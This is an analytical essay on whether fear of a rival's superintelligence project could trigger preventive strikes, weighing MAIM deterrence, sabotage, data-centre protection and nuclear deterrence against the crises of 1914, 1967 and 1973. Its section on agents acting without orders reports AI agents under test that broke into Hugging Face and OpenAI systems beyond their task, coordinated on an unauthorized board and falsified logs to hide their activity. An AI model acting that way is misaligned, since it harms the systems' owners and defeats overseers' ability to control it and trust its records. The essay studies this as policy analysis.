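False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a service watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence, and it raises the alarm over 90 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of ordinary projects. On average it would raise 2.8 alarms, of which 1.9, or about two in three, would be false. These figures are invented and probably overstate how accurate a real service would be.

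Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM depends on governments acting on what they see. A better reply is that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax. Oscar Delaney, Wildeford's co-author, also expects China to be able to follow American projects closely, according to his review for IAPS. He adds that spying on a project can't reveal to China what the finished technology will do.

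Israeli officers in 1973 misjudged Sadat's intentions, but they knew what tanks could do. A government watching a rival's AI project might misjudge both the rival's intentions and the power of the system being built.

### Whether one strike would be enough

Egypt could not replace the aircraft it lost on 5 June 1967 before the war ended, but a finished AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another building. The researchers may also survive an attack, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild data centres or train its models elsewhere.

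In an early critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects wasn't credible. As Mazarr summarizes it, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The three also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A state that stops its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid an attack.

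Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. They also think attackers could cut the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Even Israel's success in 1967 was temporary, since Egypt had 620 aircraft six years later. The value of sabotage depends on how long it delays a project and how much that delay matters. Six months could matter a great deal if an AI lead grows quickly. Because a finished model is easy to copy, a first strike would be less decisive than in 1967, but an attacker would still have reason to strike before training ended.

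### Whether to protect the data centres

MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and they think a hidden, heavily fortified race would cause panic.

Frelinger and Mueller take nearly the opposite view in their AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack means to survive it and only then respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop answers to a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. Their strategy is meant to work whatever course AI progress takes, and it doesn't require either side to threaten the other's projects.

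Israel's restraint in 1973 supports the idea behind Rideout, because a state that expects to survive a first strike can risk waiting. Mueller's own chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues identifies two problems with protection. A government has to pay most of the cost in advance, and an AI industry has so many weak points that protecting some may only lead the attacker to target others.

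A rival's reaction also depends on what a government protects. Fortifying a hospital's computers or a power grid threatens nobody. But a rival fears the AI project itself, so protecting the project is closer to sheltering an army that might later invade. Rideout would probably calm a rival most if it began with essential services and military defences, though that would leave the project exposed for longer.

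### Steps short of war

In July 1914, European governments had few options between diplomacy and mobilization. A state that feared an AI project would have more. Delaney's list for IAPS begins with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut a data centre's cables. It then moves through assassinating researchers to missile strikes and nuclear weapons. Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, thinks small attacks could show a rival where the limits are while there is still time to negotiate.

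A small attack conveys a message only if the victim recognizes it as an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who was responsible, since a ruined training run is ruined either way. But an engineer who blames a software fault won't learn that a foreign government wants the project to stop. An attacker that hides its role to avoid retaliation also makes its demand harder to understand.

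Mueller sees a danger in sabotage methods that require little of the attacker. If a government values success at 50 and must give up 30 to make an attempt, the attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 60 per cent chance of working. If the government must give up only 1, a chance above 2 per cent is enough. Making such sabotage unlikely to succeed may therefore not deter it.

Small attacks can also add up to a large risk. If each has a 3 per cent chance of leading to war, ten of them together have about a 26 per cent chance, assuming the risks are independent. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. That might deter China from sabotage, but it also means neither side knows exactly how much sabotage is safe.

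Delaney estimates the probability of the three claims behind MAIM: about 70 per cent that China fears losing its power, then 60 per cent that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, then 60 per cent that the United States backs down. Together, these imply about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works and about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively but the United States carries on. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, but they make MAIM look much less settled than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim.

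### Nuclear weapons and the gain from being first

Fearon, whose bargaining argument applied to 1914, thinks advanced AI won't undo the effects of nuclear weapons. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state without AGI could still destroy some of its attacker's cities, so invading it would be very dangerous. To prevent that retaliation, the attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at about the same time, and it could never test the whole operation beforehand. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole attack would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time.

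The defender could also make the task harder by isolating its command systems from outside networks, adding decoys or even smuggling warheads into the attacker's country. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends on how much each side cares as well as how strong it is.

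If he is right, falling behind in AI is less frightening to a government than the growth of Russia's army was to German generals. A government whose nuclear weapons preserved its independence could move from the middle row of the earlier table to the top row, where an open strike on data centres is never worthwhile.

Nuclear weapons don't always deter smaller attacks, however, such as Egypt's limited war against nuclear-armed Israel in 1973. Fearon also accepts that AI might weaken existing nuclear forces before their owners could adapt, and that in an intense crisis each side might fear a first strike by the other. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, suggesting that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon can't rule out every capability a superintelligence might have, but he asks those who predict such a breakthrough to explain how it would overcome the defender's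 countermeasures.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even the conventional military gains from AGI would be decisive. He uses "first-mover advantage" to mean the gain from developing AGI first rather than from striking first. In war, opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Opponents also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine did when they answered drones with jamming and nets. Weisiger thinks AGI would make its biggest difference in cyberwarfare, but even there it could not reliably reach systems with no outside connection.

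The best answer to Weisiger is that a small lead in time might become a large lead in capability once AI does its own research. Even then, somebody would have to build the new weapons and train people to use them. Mueller expects armies and economies to take more than a few years to absorb AGI. He also thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans develop AGI first, and then to steal what they could and try to use it better.

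Leaders could still attack over a gain that turned out to be small. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of the race could dominate everyone else, but they still count preventive war among its dangers, because governments might start one if they merely believed the winner could dominate. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND crisis exercises in which participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures.

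If Weisiger is right about AI but leaders don't believe him, the comparison with 1914 becomes stronger, because those leaders would be repeating the generals' mistake of overrating the offensive.

### Companies and agents that act without orders

Armies belong to governments, but private companies build the leading American AI models, and their AI agents sometimes do things nobody asked for. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out, from start to finish, an intrusion into the company, which hosts AI models and data. Four days later, the company had still not publicly identified the attacker or the kind of model used, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) linked the intrusion to a test of its own models.

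About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to figures from the research institute METR reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to find a way past a common hacking test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). VOA reports that they also falsified logs to hide their activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

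If the victim had been a Chinese AI company, Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders using stolen passwords and covering their tracks, as they might in a state operation. Washington might have truthfully denied any involvement before it knew that an American company was responsible. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement, the same time Austria-Hungary took in 1914 to go from delivering its ultimatum to declaring war.

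Some of the evidence would have supported an innocent explanation. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, and a state attacking China would have had little reason to do that. But to use this evidence, OpenAI would have had to show Beijing embarrassing details of its own security. An outside review might not have satisfied Beijing either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research firms METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

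Since the attack, Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their models also hacked real systems during tests. These admissions make it easier to believe that the next attack is an accident, so a government that orders an attack has a better cover story.

The actual incident did not cause an international crisis, and governments are used to hacking by criminals. Violence without clear orders isn't new either, since the Sarajevo plot and the Egyptian attack planned for May 1967 may both have lacked a government's approval. With AI agents, governments could more often have to work out who is responsible, and have less time to do it.

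Private ownership may also make deliberate domination seem less likely. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could effectively control and use AGI built by an American company. That would lower q, the chance that a rival uses its AI to dominate, but it would not reassure China about accidents.

### Which lessons carry over

The older crises remain useful analogues for fear and judgment, but less so where the comparison depends on how armies moved. For each verdict, the last column of the table gives an observation that would change it.

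| Lesson from the older crises | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being weaker later can lead a state to attack when no attack on it is imminent | Survives | A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead, but prepares only to catch up |
| A state that can absorb a first blow has less reason to strike first | Survives | Good evidence that work to protect AI projects provoked sabotage |
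| Seeing a rival's preparations doesn't reveal its intentions | Survives | Trials in which inspectors reliably tell a bid for superintelligence from commercial AI |
| Leaders have trouble checking experts' claims that delay is dangerous | Survives | Independent estimates of AI progress that reach leaders quickly and prove accurate |
| A first strike can win a decisive advantage within hours | Weakens | A non-nuclear attack that sets a leading AI project back by years |
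| A patron can hold back a state that wants to attack | Weakens | The United States or China dropping a planned attack because an ally or supplier objected |
| Leaders' direct messages can explain an alarming event | Weakens | A government quickly explaining an AI agent's intrusion, with details that the other side can check |
| One visible order can start a race between war plans | Fails | Governments adopting a common threshold and planning immediate attacks on anyone who crosses it |
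| Losing the race to prepare can mean invasion and conquest | Fails for nuclear powers | Proof that AI can find hidden submarines or disable isolated nuclear command systems |

An agreed threshold for AI development would make violations easier to recognize, but it could also recreate the danger of 1914 if both sides planned to attack as soon as the other crossed it. Germany's war plan of 1914 had no range of responses, whereas Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests one for violations of agreed safety standards. A violator could first lose access to advanced chips, then face trade sanctions, with the threat of force kept for extreme cases.
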